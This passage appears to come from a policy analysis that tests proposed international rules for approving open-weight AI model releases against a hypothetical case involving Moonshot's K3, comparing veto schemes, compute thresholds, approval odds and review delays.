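Suppose an agreement had existed in July between the United States, China and three other members, and that China had voted yes, the United States had voted no because of its complaints, and the other three had voted based on their test results. But the United States might not have objected, since the White House decided in August to leave open-weight models out of its own testing programme.

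Suppose also that members need one month for tests and a joint body needs two more to settle a dispute. A month seems realistic. Webster described the American and British analysis on 17 August, 32 days after the launch, although it may have covered less than a full review would. The rules would then treat K3 like this:

| Rule | Who acts | Likely result | Delay | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
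| Single approval | China | Published | None beyond China's own review | Beijing could approve for prestige or trade |
| Certified home regulator | China, if certified | Published | China's own review | Members could deny China a certificate for political reasons |
| National release gate | China's regulator | Published if it passes Chinese tests | China's own review | Washington could call China non-compliant to keep chips from it |
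| One multinational developer | The consortium | Never trained, if China had joined | Indefinite | Whoever runs the consortium controls the technology |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Nobody, because the ban applies automatically | Never trained | Indefinite | Either power could block a higher limit |
| Shared standards or recognised tests | China | Published | None | Each side could favour standards that its own models pass |
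| Any-member veto | United States | Blocked | Indefinite | Washington could trade its vote for concessions |
| Veto that needs a new failed test after six months | United States | Blocked at first | At least seven months | Washington could design a test that K3 would fail |
| Two objections block | United States and one other member | Uncertain | One month | Washington could put pressure on an ally |
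| Three of five | The other three members | Published if two approve | One month | Both powers could lobby the three |
| One approval, then objection and referral | United States objects, joint body decides | Published if two of the three approve | Three months | Washington could object to gain time |
| Reverse consensus | A panel of the other three | Published if two approve | One month | Either power could try to influence who sits on the panel |
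| Levels of danger | Whoever classifies K3 | Depends on the measure | None to indefinite | Members could argue over the measure to get the result they want |

If the other three members are as accurate as the regulators in the earlier example and two of them must approve, K3's chance of approval is the same as with the panel above, 90% if it is safe and 2.8% if it is dangerous. If two objections block a release, all three must approve, because Washington has already objected. A safe K3 then gets through only 51% of the time, and a dangerous one 0.1%.

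#### What counts as a reason to refuse?

Washington's complaint about chips concerns how Moonshot trained K3, and an unlawfully trained model can be harmless. The complaint would not qualify if members could refuse a release only on safety grounds, as in the EU's medicines procedure. Washington could then cite the finding about K3's safeguards, but that is weak evidence against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The comparison with American models matters more, and it favours K3. But it doesn't settle the question, because attackers can use an open model without a company monitoring them, while the stronger American models mostly run on their developers' servers.

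Members could refuse models trained on chips that a company obtained in violation of American export controls. If they approved such a model, the company would keep the reputation and customers it gained from the release, and others would have less reason to obey the controls. But to refuse it, the body would have to judge an alleged violation of American law, with evidence that might come from American intelligence agencies and that Beijing would dispute. Washington can punish a violation without a vote on the release, for example by tightening its controls on the company's access to chips. An agreement that kept chip violations out of release decisions would give Washington fewer opportunities to use a safety vote as leverage.

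#### Which level would K3 belong to?

K3 is above the parameter threshold in China's draft, but probably below its computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Belfield uses the same computing threshold, so under his plan Moonshot probably would not have had to notify anyone before training K3, but regulators would still test the model before release. K3 almost certainly exceeds the 10^24 operations at which the 2025 draft treaty bans training, since training the much smaller DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many.

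The same model could therefore be routine, in need of a licence or illegal, depending on which threshold the members had chosen. Testing what K3 can do would be a better measure, but members would have to agree in advance how capable is too capable. The American and British analysis compared K3 with the best American models. Comparing it with the best open-weight models already available would better show how much harm its release could add, because attackers can already use those models.

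#### How much would the delay matter?

Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. A one-month review would have moved publication from 27 July to the middle of August, and users could have kept using the hosted version in the meantime. That delay is a minor drawback if the review can catch a dangerous model.

A six-month refusal starting in mid-August would have kept the weights private until mid-February 2027, when Moonshot would normally have had a successor ready. Washington could therefore take away most of K3's value as an open model without having to show that it was dangerous.
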